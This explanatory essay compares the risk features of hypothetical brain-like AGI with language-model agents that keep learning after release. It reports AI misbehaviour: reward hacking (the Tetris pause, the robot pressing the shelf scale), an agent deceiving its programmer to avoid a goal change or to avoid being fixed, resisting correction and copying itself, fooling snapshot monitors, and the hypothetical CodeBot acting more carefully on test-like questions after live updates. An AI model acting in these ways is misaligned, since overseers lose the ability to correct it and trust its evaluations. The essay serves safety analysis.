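# Which risk features of brain-like AGI appear in language-model agents that keep learning

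## What brain-like AGI is and why four of its features are thought dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could do the full range of human mental work, including founding a company or developing a new science, without anyone stepping in to keep the work on track. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version that uses the main learning methods of the human brain, above all model-based reinforcement learning that never stops. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, a rule scores the results, and behaviour that led to high scores becomes more likely. The learning is model-based if the program also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan.

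Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written since 2022 about how such a machine would work and why, given current knowledge, it would probably be dangerous. His argument relies largely on four features of the design. An explicit reward function, the scoring rule, forms the machine's goals. Those goals keep changing as it learns. It plans by predicting consequences. And it never stops training, so no version of it is final.

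Unlike brain-like AGI, the AI systems in wide use today start as language models trained to predict human text. But developers now run these models as agents that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and they have been adding memory, further training after release and heavier reinforcement learning. Each addition seems to resemble one of the four features, at least slightly. How close the resemblance is remains an empirical question, and the answer may differ among the four.

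### A brain in two parts

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether each part learns from scratch. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and become useful only through experience, much as a neural network with random weights is useless before training. Byrnes (2026) estimates in *Two subsystems* that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum. He calls this the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, and its wiring comes mostly from the genome.

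The Steering Subsystem has many narrow rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold or running from a dark shape that grows overhead. Some of these rules act on the body directly. Others send training signals to the learning part, the most important of which is reward. For instance, when an animal is short of food, the Steering Subsystem starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. Byrnes uses differences in reward to explain why a squirrel's cortex learns to do squirrel things and a human cortex learns to do human things, although the two run roughly similar learning algorithms.

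The genome cannot attach a reaction to a particular neuron in the visual cortex, because what each neuron will come to represent can't be known in advance. On Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem therefore has crude senses of its own, such as the superior colliculus for vision. These can detect a looming bird but not debt or professional standing, which people also care about intensely. Byrnes proposes that the learning part of the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal that the Steering Subsystem is about to send, from whatever the animal is currently thinking. Through these predictions, a thought about an admired colleague can trigger an old inborn circuit for shame. One of the predictors estimates how good or bad the thought is overall, and it closely resembles the value function in AI.

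In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, a researcher who has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals describes this theory of the brain as supported, but far from validated in its details. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect to find the rules that evolution built in, though one might also expect this if those regions simply have many unrelated bodily jobs. Songbirds offer evidence closer to the mechanism. Dopamine neurons in a young bird respond to whether a note came out nearer to the tutor's song or further from it, and this error signal fades when the bird sings to a mate. The bird's reward therefore depends both on an internal comparison with a remembered song and on whether the bird is singing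 to another bird.

Many people reject the premise. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes (2026) lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, among the opponents. They think the cortex has evolved modules for particular jobs. Byrnes counts Jeff Hawkins and computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly among those who agree with him about the premise, though Hawkins thinks catastrophic AGI accidents are not a risk.

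The safety argument depends only partly on this dispute. Programmers can build agents with a learning part and a hand-written reward function, and have done so, whether or not brains work that way. But if the opponents were right, there would be less reason to expect such an agent to reach general intelligence.

Byrnes studies brain-like AGI as a threat model and does not propose building it. He expects researchers to get there eventually, by copying the brain's methods or reinventing them. When pressed for a date, he says 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could be sooner or later. His definition in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) excludes simulations of individual brains and networks of artificial spiking neurons, and it does not require human-like drives. He thinks the safety profile of brain-like AGI is closer to that of MuZero than to that of a language model. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned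 chess, Go and Atari games by planning inside a model it had built from experience. It is a useful reference point because the function of each part is clear. Byrnes points out that if its reward function is set to return zero for everything, MuZero will output random moves forever, and no wants of any kind will appear by themselves.

### One step of actor-critic learning

Byrnes places both MuZero and the brain in a broad family called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The actor proposes actions. The critic, or value function, is a learned estimate of future reward. The world model predicts what will happen after an action.

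Suppose a warehouse robot is holding a parcel in front of a shelf, and its reward function gives 1 for each parcel shelved. The actor proposes putting the parcel on the shelf. The world model predicts that the parcel will then be on the shelf and the robot will be empty-handed in the aisle. The value function scores this predicted result. If the score compares well with those of the alternatives, the robot carries out the plan; otherwise it drops the plan and the actor proposes another. Byrnes thinks that animals make many of these comparisons in sequence, as when a person decides to go to the gym and then thinks of the café. The reward function gives a reward only after the robot has acted, and the learning algorithm uses that reward to correct the value function.

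The standard correction is temporal-difference learning. Write s for the situation before the action, s′ for the situation after it, V for the value function's estimate and r for the reward that arrived. Then

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and V(s) rises by α times the error. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience can move the estimate.

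Suppose the robot's value function gives the moment before shelving a value of V(s) = 0.5. Shelving the parcel earns a reward of r = 1 and leaves the robot empty-handed in the aisle, a state worth only V(s′) = 0.2 because the next parcel is some way off. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.68, which is positive because the outcome was better than estimated. With α = 0.1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.568. If the same thing happens again, the error is 0.612 and the value rises to about 0.629. As long as V(s′) doesn't change, further repetitions move the value towards 1.18 in smaller and smaller steps. The activity of some dopamine neurons closely parallels this error term, a finding that did much to make reinforcement learning a respectable theory of the brain.

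Two features of this loop matter for safety. The programmers write r but not the value function V, which starts out random and is shaped by the rewards r gives. The agent also uses V to judge plans before acting on them. It may therefore know that an act would bring a large reward and still have no motivation to do it, because its value function has not learned from experiencing that reward, just as reading about cocaine does not make people addicted to it. So a brain-like AGI would generally try to do whatever its past rewards had taught it to rate highly rather than try to maximise its reward, and these goals can differ.

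### Why an explicit reward function worries people

Byrnes writes that the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a "reward function slot", into which its builders can put anything. He sorts the possible drives into three groups. The first is drives the machine may need in order to become intelligent at all, such as curiosity early in training. The second is the rest of the human drives, including compassion, guilt and loyalty. The third is anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to raise a company's bank balance. He argues that intelligence does not bring compassion with it, since high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well enough without the usual social instincts. An AGI would have compassion only if somebody worked out how the human version operates and then persuaded developers to include it. He guesses that the genome specifies the human version with the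 equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

Even developers who mean well and write down a careful approximation of what they want run into Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising hard for a measure achieves it at the expense of what it stood for. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026) gives examples from ordinary machine learning. A program trained to survive at Tetris learned to pause the game indefinitely, and an automated search for image classifiers found one that inferred the labels from the files' locations on the hard drive. This can easily happen with the warehouse robot too. If a scale under the shelf triggers the reward, the robot also earns a 1 by resting its arm on the shelf, and the update is calculated in exactly the same way.

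Byrnes argues that a machine can understand what its designers meant without adopting their intention. He therefore agrees with the common reply that a really intelligent machine would understand its designers, but doesn't think this addresses the danger. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and meant people to eat their children. People would understand the aliens' intention, but would fight them.

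A better reply is to train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use it as the reward function. Developers of language models do something similar. Byrnes objects that a classifier works only under gentle optimisation, while an agent that has to get all its competence from reward needs strong optimisation, which would lead it to find the classifier's mistakes. More examples also cannot remove an ambiguity in the reward. A signal that punishes the agent for lying can arrive only when somebody notices the lie, so it fits "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" equally well. He concludes that any reward function based only on outward behaviour will produce a badly misaligned AGI, and that the reward must depend partly on what the agent is thinking. The ambiguity by itself supports a much weaker claim, that the reward history does not rule out the bad reading. Whether an agent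 would settle on that reading depends on which of the two is easier to learn, which is hard to judge for a machine that does not exist.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) raises a similar worry without drawing on neuroscience. It attributes the gap between what a developer intends and what a model learns to errors in estimation and in specifying the goal. It argues that the risk stays contained while optimisation is limited, but that unlimited optimisation ends in loss of control. So the amount of optimisation matters as well as the presence of a reward function, especially when comparing systems whose reward functions differ greatly in strength.

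The explicit slot also has advantages. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, by selecting drives that then shaped people, whereas programmers will choose the drives directly. This is one reason Byrnes is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. *Human preferences as RL critic values* goes further and suggests that if a separate critic largely governs what the agent does, people may find it easier to read and edit that critic than to understand the more tangled parts of the system.

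### Values that shift with learning

A brain-like AGI's value function has to change, because it starts out random and everything the agent wants comes from correcting it. This is a problem because the corrections continue after the agent has become capable, and several things can make them go wrong.

Credit can go to the wrong concept. Someone punched by one identical twin may flinch at the other, and superstitions arise in much the same way. A more serious problem is that the agent's concepts can change. Suppose an AGI aims to do what its supervisor wants, and has so far assumed that each person has one consistent set of wishes. It then learns more psychology and finds that the supervisor's wishes conflict and vary with the occasion. Its goal, though worded the same, now refers to something different. Byrnes stresses that nobody can tell when such a change will come. An AGI might be scrupulously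 helpful for seven years, then read some philosophy and come to value human lives no more than rocks.

Byrnes acknowledges that continual correction should help as well as harm. Researchers who work on language models worry about goals that fit the training situations but generalise badly to new ones. In an agent that keeps learning, the reward function responds once the agent acts in a new situation, and the value function changes accordingly. *Foom & Doom 2* therefore confines the problem to two cases. The first is an irreversible act, such as editing the reward function or sending a copy of the agent out onto the internet, where the correction comes too late. The second is deliberate avoidance, as when people refuse an addictive drug so that they never learn to want it. Correction helps only if the reward function is right, however, because it pulls the agent towards what the code actually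 rewards, even where that differs from what the designers intended.

A capable agent also has a reason to resist correction, because it is more likely to achieve nearly any goal if it keeps that goal. Designers therefore need the agent to be too weak to interfere with its own training at first, and to approve of being trained once it is strong enough to interfere. Byrnes calls the handoff between these two stages terrifying and has no method for timing it.

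### Planning that treats people as means

An agent that has preferences about the future and can plan for them tends to find the same few intermediate steps useful, whatever its goal. This is called instrumental convergence. Byrnes's example is an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to change the AGI's goal. It predicts that allowing the change would make a cure less likely and that tricking the programmer would let its work continue, so it scores the second plan higher. It needs no malice or desire to survive for survival's sake to reach this conclusion. The same reasoning gives it grounds to acquire money and make copies of itself.

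An agent that plans this way treats people as parts of its environment. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man named Ahmed standing in a queue for ice cream. The observer learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds Ahmed being there, but these facts don't make the observer want to queue unless he already wanted ice cream. Most humans also pick up a bit of fellow feeling or an urge to fit in, because they have inborn social drives. An agent without those drives would learn all about people, including what they want and how they react, and would use that knowledge as it uses knowledge of any other complicated mechanism. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends this argument into a forecast about superintelligence generally.

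The argument applies only if the agent cares about outcomes far enough in the future, because acquiring money or keeping secrets takes time to produce a benefit. Byrnes puts the dangerous range at weeks, months or longer. These preferences about future outcomes, which he calls consequentialist, must also outweigh the agent's other preferences. Humans want outcomes, but they also want to be a good friend or keep their word while pursuing them, and with this mixture they still built science and a world economy. Byrnes takes that as evidence that an AGI could be powerful without being a pure consequentialist, and he again disagrees with Yudkowsky's view as he understands it. He sees no way to remove consequentialist preferences altogether, because an agent that does not want to get things done will not get much done, and a less careful competitor will build an agent that does want to.

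The worry also applies to AGI without a brain-like design. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AGIs trained like the leading models of the time could learn to deceive to get higher reward, and could form internal goals that conflict with human interests and extend beyond the situations they were trained in.

This kind of planning is worse than an ordinary engineering fault because it undermines the usual way of fixing faults. Researchers who train an agent and dislike the result turn it off, adjust the reward function and try again. For example, if a boat in the racing game Coast Runners spins in circles collecting points, its programmers might try rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course. This method works as long as the agent doesn't take it into account. An agent that plans well enough will treat the programmers'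 next intervention as another obstacle, and the simplest way to avoid it is to behave as if nothing needs fixing. Byrnes expects the method to keep producing better demonstrations until, at some level of skill, it suddenly fails.

### Training that never ends

An agent that keeps learning poses a problem even if it never resists anyone, because safety testing usually relies on the model staying fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the cycle for language models as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that the freeze is important, though people seldom notice it. Freezing the model ensures that customers use the same one that testers examined.

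A brain-like AGI has no such step. It resolves contradictions by the same process during development and on the job. Byrnes thinks its ability depends on this. Scientific progress, like evolution, needs new variants, a way of selecting the better ones, and a way of building further variants on those. An agent that can do all of this can go far beyond what its makers knew. But this also means that its good intentions at one moment guarantee little about its intentions at the next. He compares it to a newly sworn-in president who sincerely wants to stay honest. The president can give the bank passwords to a strict accountant and keep seeing a level-headed friend, but has no reliable way to control what he or she will want later.

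The obvious safeguards all work somewhat less well on an agent that keeps learning. Developers could give a snapshot of the early, trusted agent a veto over the later one, but the later one may have learned how to fool it, or may have changed for the better and be held back. They could have a weaker AI check a sample of decisions, but if the stronger agent has spent six months building up a company, each decision rests on six months of private learning, and checking one properly means redoing most of the work. They could also inspect the agent's internals, but they would have to pause it repeatedly as the internals changed, while a rival firm let its own agent run. None of these objections is decisive, but they suggest that the speed and size of the changes matter a good deal, since most of the safeguards still work on an agent that changes slightly once a month, in ways that people can read.

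### How developers make a language model

A language model, by contrast, is trained in stages. Pretraining adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. This is imitative learning, because the model comes to produce what a human would have written in the same context. Next, in training on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly, often with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained version. Then, in outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable results, such as code that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Byrnes thinks that current models get their abilities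 overwhelmingly from the imitative stage, and most of his reassurance about them depends on this view.

Reinforcement learning thus comes late in a language model's training and adjusts a model that already behaves in human-like ways, whereas in a brain-like AGI it would build the behaviour from nothing. Somewhere between the two is a hybrid agent, a language-model agent to which developers have added lasting learning after release, heavy reinforcement learning or an explicit planner.

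### What would count as having each feature

The words "reward", "memory" and "planning" each cover very different mechanisms, so shared terms are weak evidence that two systems share a feature. A feature counts as present if it works in deployed systems much as it would in the brain-like design. It counts as partial if it works only during training, in one component, in research systems or within tight limits. It counts as absent if there is no good evidence of it.

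| Feature | Present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward function | A written scoring rule is the main source of what agents in use aim at | The rule shapes some aims, or adjusts aims that came from imitation | No good evidence that reward affects aims |
| Shifting values | Agents in ordinary use change their aims lastingly through their own learning | Such shifts occur only in experiments, in one component such as a memory file, or within narrow limits | Learning in use changes knowledge and skill only |
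| Consequentialist planning | Agents in use regularly choose by predicting results and comparing how desirable they are, over long stretches | They do so on short or narrow tasks, or only with a planner that researchers have added | No good evidence that predicted results drive the choice |
| Endless training | Agents in use go on learning without a set limit, and no version stays fixed | Learning after release happens in notes, small add-on weights, scheduled updates or research systems | Every session starts from the same state |

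The planning row is the hardest to apply. A written plan is weak evidence of planning, because a model that has read many human plans can write a convincing one without comparing any outcomes. The evidence is stronger if the model's choice changes when researchers alter only what an action will lead to. It is stronger still if they can find the model's internal prediction of the outcome and change the choice by altering that prediction. Shifting values are hard to distinguish from changed beliefs. An agent that stops asking permission may care less about permission, or may have learned that its user always says yes. Behaviour in a single setting can't distinguish these explanations, so a test would have to move the agent to a user who sometimes says no.

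## How language-model agents keep learning after release

A language model with fixed weights starts every session in the same state. If it spends an hour on Monday working out how to run a project's tests, it has to work that out again on Tuesday, unless something changed that lasts beyond the session. Continual learning means making lasting changes to an agent during use so that it gains knowledge or skill without losing what it had.

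The condition about not losing things comes from catastrophic forgetting, an old problem in which training a neural network on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks relied on, and performance on those tasks collapses. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, argues that the field has concentrated too much on forgetting. It defines continual learning as growing more competent while the world changes, so an agent that forgets nothing but still quotes last year's tax rates would not meet this definition. This is a useful correction, because replacing an outdated fact should not count as losing something.

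Under either definition, an agent can learn without any change to its weights. Five parts of the agent can change in lasting ways: the model's weights, its context (the text in front of the model as it works), memory banks outside the model, the program that calls the model and acts on its output, and the tools the agent can use.

### One lesson in five places

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests and several fail. After investigating, it finds that they pass only if the computer's time zone is set to UTC.

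At first the lesson exists only in the context, along with the user's messages, the files the agent has opened and the error messages. The model can use it at every later step without anyone deciding to save it. It disappears when the session ends, so starting a new session undoes it. In a long session it may disappear sooner, because many agents use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, warns that the summary loses detail and notes that the agent program OpenClaw can prompt the model to save important information to files before compaction. Context therefore supports continual learning only if a session runs for a very long time or the agent carries its summaries forward.

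The agent can instead write a line about UTC in a memory bank. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes this feature in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The feature is on by default, and the model decides what to save. At the start of each session, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them. The user can edit or delete any of these files. Claude Code also reads instruction files that people write, named CLAUDE.md. The model usually follows the text in both kinds of file but can ignore it.

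A change to the surrounding program can turn the advice into a rule. Claude Code has hooks, commands that run at fixed points whether or not the model calls them. A developer could add a hook that blocks any test run in another time zone. The rule would hold until somebody deleted the hook, even in sessions where the note was not in the model's context. But people may forget the hook is there, and a bug that appears only in other time zones would go unnoticed.

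The agent could also make a tool, in this case a short script that sets the time zone and runs the tests. It stores the working code with a description of its purpose, and the lesson takes effect whenever the model uses the script. Deleting the script removes the lesson, though other scripts may depend on that script by then. Some agents build libraries of scripts and written procedures this way.

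Putting the lesson into the weights takes training. The developer collects the session, probably with thousands of others, and adjusts the weights to make the successful behaviour more likely. The model then doesn't need to look the lesson up, because the changed weights affect everything it does. This might help it with time zones in projects it has never seen, but it might also lead it to set UTC where that is wrong. The developer can't remove the habit by deleting a line. They can restore an earlier copy of the weights, which discards everything else the model has learned since, or train against the habit and hope the rest survives. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that safety training is stored in the same weights, so an update could weaken that too.

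An adapter makes this easier to reverse. The developer trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the original model. But in all five cases, undoing what the agent learned restores only the agent. If it has spent a month changing code because of a mistake, those changes remain.

### What makes one update riskier than another

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes updates by how tightly they are bounded, how easily people can read them, and how many copies of the agent share them.

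A bounded update limits how much the agent can differ from the version that people tested. Notes added to a model with fixed weights are bounded in one useful sense, because deleting them restores exactly the tested model. But a note's length is a poor measure of its effect. An agent that acted on the short note "The user has approved all deletions" could do a lot of damage.

Training methods that update an agent's weights often limit how far a single update can move the model, but they tend to measure from a recent version. A hundred small steps in the same direction can then add up to a large change without any step exceeding the limit. Limiting the total change would require comparing the model with the version that passed the safety tests.

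An update is legible if people can read and check it. The line about UTC is legible, but a change spread over billions of weights generally is not, although researchers can sometimes work out part of what it does. Legibility helps only if someone reads the notes, which becomes less likely as the number of notes grows. Even someone who understands a note may fail to predict how the model will apply it.

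The more agents share a memory, the further a mistake in it can spread. Claude Code keeps its automatic notes on one machine, so a wrong note about time zones might waste one developer's afternoon. If all of a company's agents read that note, it could waste every developer's afternoon, though more people could also notice the mistake. The worst combination in the essay is an opaque memory that many copies share, with no limit on how much it can change them. The essay expresses the hope that companies will not release agents with no limit on their updates to the general public.

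### What products do in late 2026

Products usually store memories as text. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's overview of the field, notes that most chat platforms now have some form of written memory for personalisation. Anthropic changed the format of Claude's chat memory in July 2026. According to MemOS, a company that sells memory software, it went from a daily summary to separate entries in categories, which the model reads and updates during conversations. Separate entries should be easier to check and correct than a summary that changes every day.

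Businesses that build their own agents on Claude can have several agents share stores of files, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. A developer can make a company-wide store read-only and let agents write only to individual users' stores. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can roll changes back, so even a shared memory is fairly easy to trace and repair.

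In May 2026 Anthropic added a process called dreaming to Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled job that goes through past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memory. Compaction, by contrast, works only within a single conversation with a single agent (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Developers can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes first. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of notes on the product's documentation, adds that one job can cover up to 100 sessions and writes its result to a new store, leaving the old one untouched, so developers can discard a result they dislike. In October 2026 dreaming was still a research preview that developers had to request access to.

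Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) opens with the problem that an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what will matter. The study tested its remedy, dreaming, partly on the game Pokémon Red. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams* describes how Claude had noted a building on the wrong side of a mountain and kept falling off the same ledge. A dream checked the note against the record of play and corrected it, and the run with the corrected note reached the next city at action 1,935. The run with the wrong note and the run without memory never got past the mountain.

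More notes do not necessarily help. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps of the game and won one badge, while the much newer Fable 5 kept nine files and won four. Fable 5 is a stronger model in general, so its extra badges can't be credited to note-taking alone. A benchmark result in *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) is better evidence that notes can do harm. Once facts had changed, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, against 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

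Agents that share a memory can overwrite each other's work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, several agents writing to a single file kept only 41 of 57 facts for this reason. Dreaming then rewrote the memory instructions to give each contract its own page, and the agents kept all 57. Anthropic also urges caution about promoting a note into the text that every session loads, since an error there reaches every session.

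None of this changes the model's weights. By 杨's account, Anthropic's definition of agent memory explicitly excludes such changes, and an agent on this design gets new weights only when its developer releases a new model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, replaced its Composer 2 model of March 2026 with Composer 2.5. Cursor built both on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the lesson about UTC were stored in a text file, it would survive such a replacement because the new model could read the file. If it were stored in an adapter, the developer would probably have to retrain the adapter, since an adapter is fitted to a particular model's weights.

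Cursor has also trained Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if it finds no serious regression. In a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

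Adapters that learn from use are still closer to research than to these products, and the case for them depends on whether some lessons can't be recorded in notes.

### When notes are enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on the same tests, using one small open model, Qwen3-8B. The model goes through a series of stages in a fixed order. Between stages, a method may change anything, whether the weights, the instructions, an external memory or an adapter. After every stage the researchers test the model on all the stages, including those still to come.

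Write R(i, j) for the score on stage j after the model has learned from stages 1 to i, with i = 0 for the model before any learning. With K stages,

backward transfer = the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = the average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over k = 2 to K

Suppose an agent scores 70 percent on a project just after learning it and 55 percent after learning two more. This drop is forgetting, and it contributes −15 points to backward transfer. If learning other projects raises the agent's score on a project it hasn't worked on yet from 40 to 50 percent, the gain contributes +10 points to forward transfer. The paper treats forward transfer as more informative because an agent can't raise it by memorising the current stage.

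Two of the methods store lessons as text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. ACE adds and drops entries in a playbook. Four of the others train all the weights, and two make smaller or temporary changes, such as adding a component that holds a compressed version of some documents.

When the stages covered unrelated subjects, methods that store lessons as text improved quickly but also lost their gains quickly. GEPA's score on financial questions rose by almost 40 percent during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. The steadiest method was self-distillation fine-tuning, which trains the model on new material while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version. It was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

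That pull towards the past became a handicap when facts changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and gave the model 500 changed facts at a time. They scored its answers from 0 to 1, separately for changed and unchanged facts. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 by the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that strengthens answers that score better than others to the same question, learned some of the new facts without this decline.

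GEPA's losses are partly due to the set-up, which rewarded the optimiser for changed facts and never included the unchanged ones, so getting those wrong did not lower its score. The text methods also put everything into one prompt or playbook. A memory bank that looks up one entry at a time might have avoided some of the interference, but the paper did not test one.

Weak patterns were harder to capture in text. In another test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. Any single report holds very little information about this, and the untrained model scored around 50 percent. Self-distillation raised accuracy on future years to about 62 percent, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO all lowered it. GEPA's instructions had filled up with generic advice about financial analysis. GRPO needs a reliable reward,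 and in this test a good prediction could easily turn out wrong by chance.

The test closest to the coding agent used chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. The 8-billion-parameter model could not complete any chain longer than one step, but after training on a stronger agent's successful attempts it completed 40 percent of the three-step chains and 6.7 percent of the ten-step ones. These results don't show whether keeping notes or updating weights works better, because the models differed in size and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent.

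*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", tested learning from an agent's own experience more directly. The system stores an agent's recent attempts and their rewards in a buffer, trains an adapter on random samples from it, and loads the updated adapter into the running agent. Each attempt can contribute to several updates, which matters after release because a real user will not repeat the same conversation 50 times for the agent to practise.

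Their agent, also Qwen3-8B, had to obey several complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker changed its approach as the agent improved. Before any learning, the attacks cut the agent's success rate from 54.3 to 27.2 percent. The researchers then ran 100 scenarios in five batches of 20, tested the agent on all the batches, and averaged the results over nine trials.

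| Method | Success on later batches before training on them | Loss on earlier batches | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not measured | not measured | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| REINFORCE++, a simpler one without a value function | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
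| Self-distillation using written feedback | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

Putting examples in the context did not help, while every version that trained the adapter did much better. With REINFORCE++, reusing old attempts improved performance when the system kept them for up to 25 updates. Performance became unstable when it kept them longer, because the agent that had produced them no longer resembled the one in training. The training method limits each change relative to the version that produced the attempt. This keeps learning stable but does not limit how far the agent can move from the original model in total.

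The result is strong for this task, but the comparison is a little unfair to text, because Fallah and colleagues gave the model past examples, whereas good notes would try to extract the lesson from them. The rewards also came from an automatic checker, which most real jobs lack. The agent got better at obeying its instructions under pressure, so training after release can strengthen behaviour that developers want as well as weaken it.

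Together, the papers suggest that text works well for a lesson that fits in a sentence and has a clear occasion for use, like the one about UTC. Weights seem to work better when the lesson is a faint pattern across thousands of cases or a skill that people would struggle to write down, such as resisting an attacker who keeps changing tactics. This division may shift, because both papers rely mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model and more capable models make better use of notes. 杨 reports that on a test of database questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down unchecked guesses, while the later Opus 5 recorded rules it had verified.

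Larger models may also handle weight updates better. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining reduce forgetting, and points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages without ruining them. But Fallah and colleagues cite a study that found forgetting got worse as models grew. The disagreement matters for products because forgetting is a main reason for developers to prefer notes over weight updates.

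### Three classes of system

The risk of continual learning depends heavily on which part of the agent changes and whether anyone outside a laboratory uses the agent, so it helps to sort the systems by these two factors.

| Class | Examples | How far updates can go | Can people read them? | Who shares them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with text memory | Claude Code, Claude Managed Agents | Deleting the memory restores the tested model | Yes | One user, a team or a company |
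| Weights updated after release | Composer under live training | As far as repeated updates take it, subject to the tests before each release | Mostly no | Everyone who gets the new version |
| Research prototypes | CLaaS, most methods in the Berkeley comparison | Varies; CLaaS limits each step but not the total | Text yes, weights mostly no | Usually only the researchers' own copies |

A model that its developer replaces every few months with a newly tested release counts as a fixed-weight system, because its weights don't change while people use it. A product that trains on live use counts as an updated-weight system even if it also keeps notes, because weights are harder to inspect and repair than notes. Anthropic's and Cursor's documents cover only their own products, and other companies may divide learning between notes and weights differently.

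A system's class can change. CLaaS connects to an existing agent through an ordinary chat interface with a one-line code change, so a company could try it on customers without rebuilding its product. The company would still need a reward it could trust and a way to check each new adapter before customers used it.

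## What remains of the line between training and deployment

Freezing a model before release keeps its test results valid and prevents later training from undoing its safety training. Safety training comes near the end of development, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge and habits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work. Safety training loses this advantage when an agent keeps learning after release, because the agent's most recent changes then come from whatever its users ask for.

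In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan points out that many methods for testing and aligning models assume a single base model that never changes. That assumption was still mostly accurate in January 2026, when *Learning to Discover at Test Time* described most AI systems as static after deployment.

### How a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to illustrate the problem. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known software vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Normally its weights would stay the same for months, until the developer trained and tested a second version. But if its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, the test results may all be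 wrong six months after release, even if nobody has attacked it.

Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Programmers push back when it refuses a request, and most of them have honest reasons, but updates that favour satisfied users teach it to give way to the dishonest ones too. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and be more careful with those than with ordinary requests. Repeating the test would then not reveal the change. If CodeBot helps someone break into a company, investigators will struggle to tell whether the original training or the later learning was responsible.

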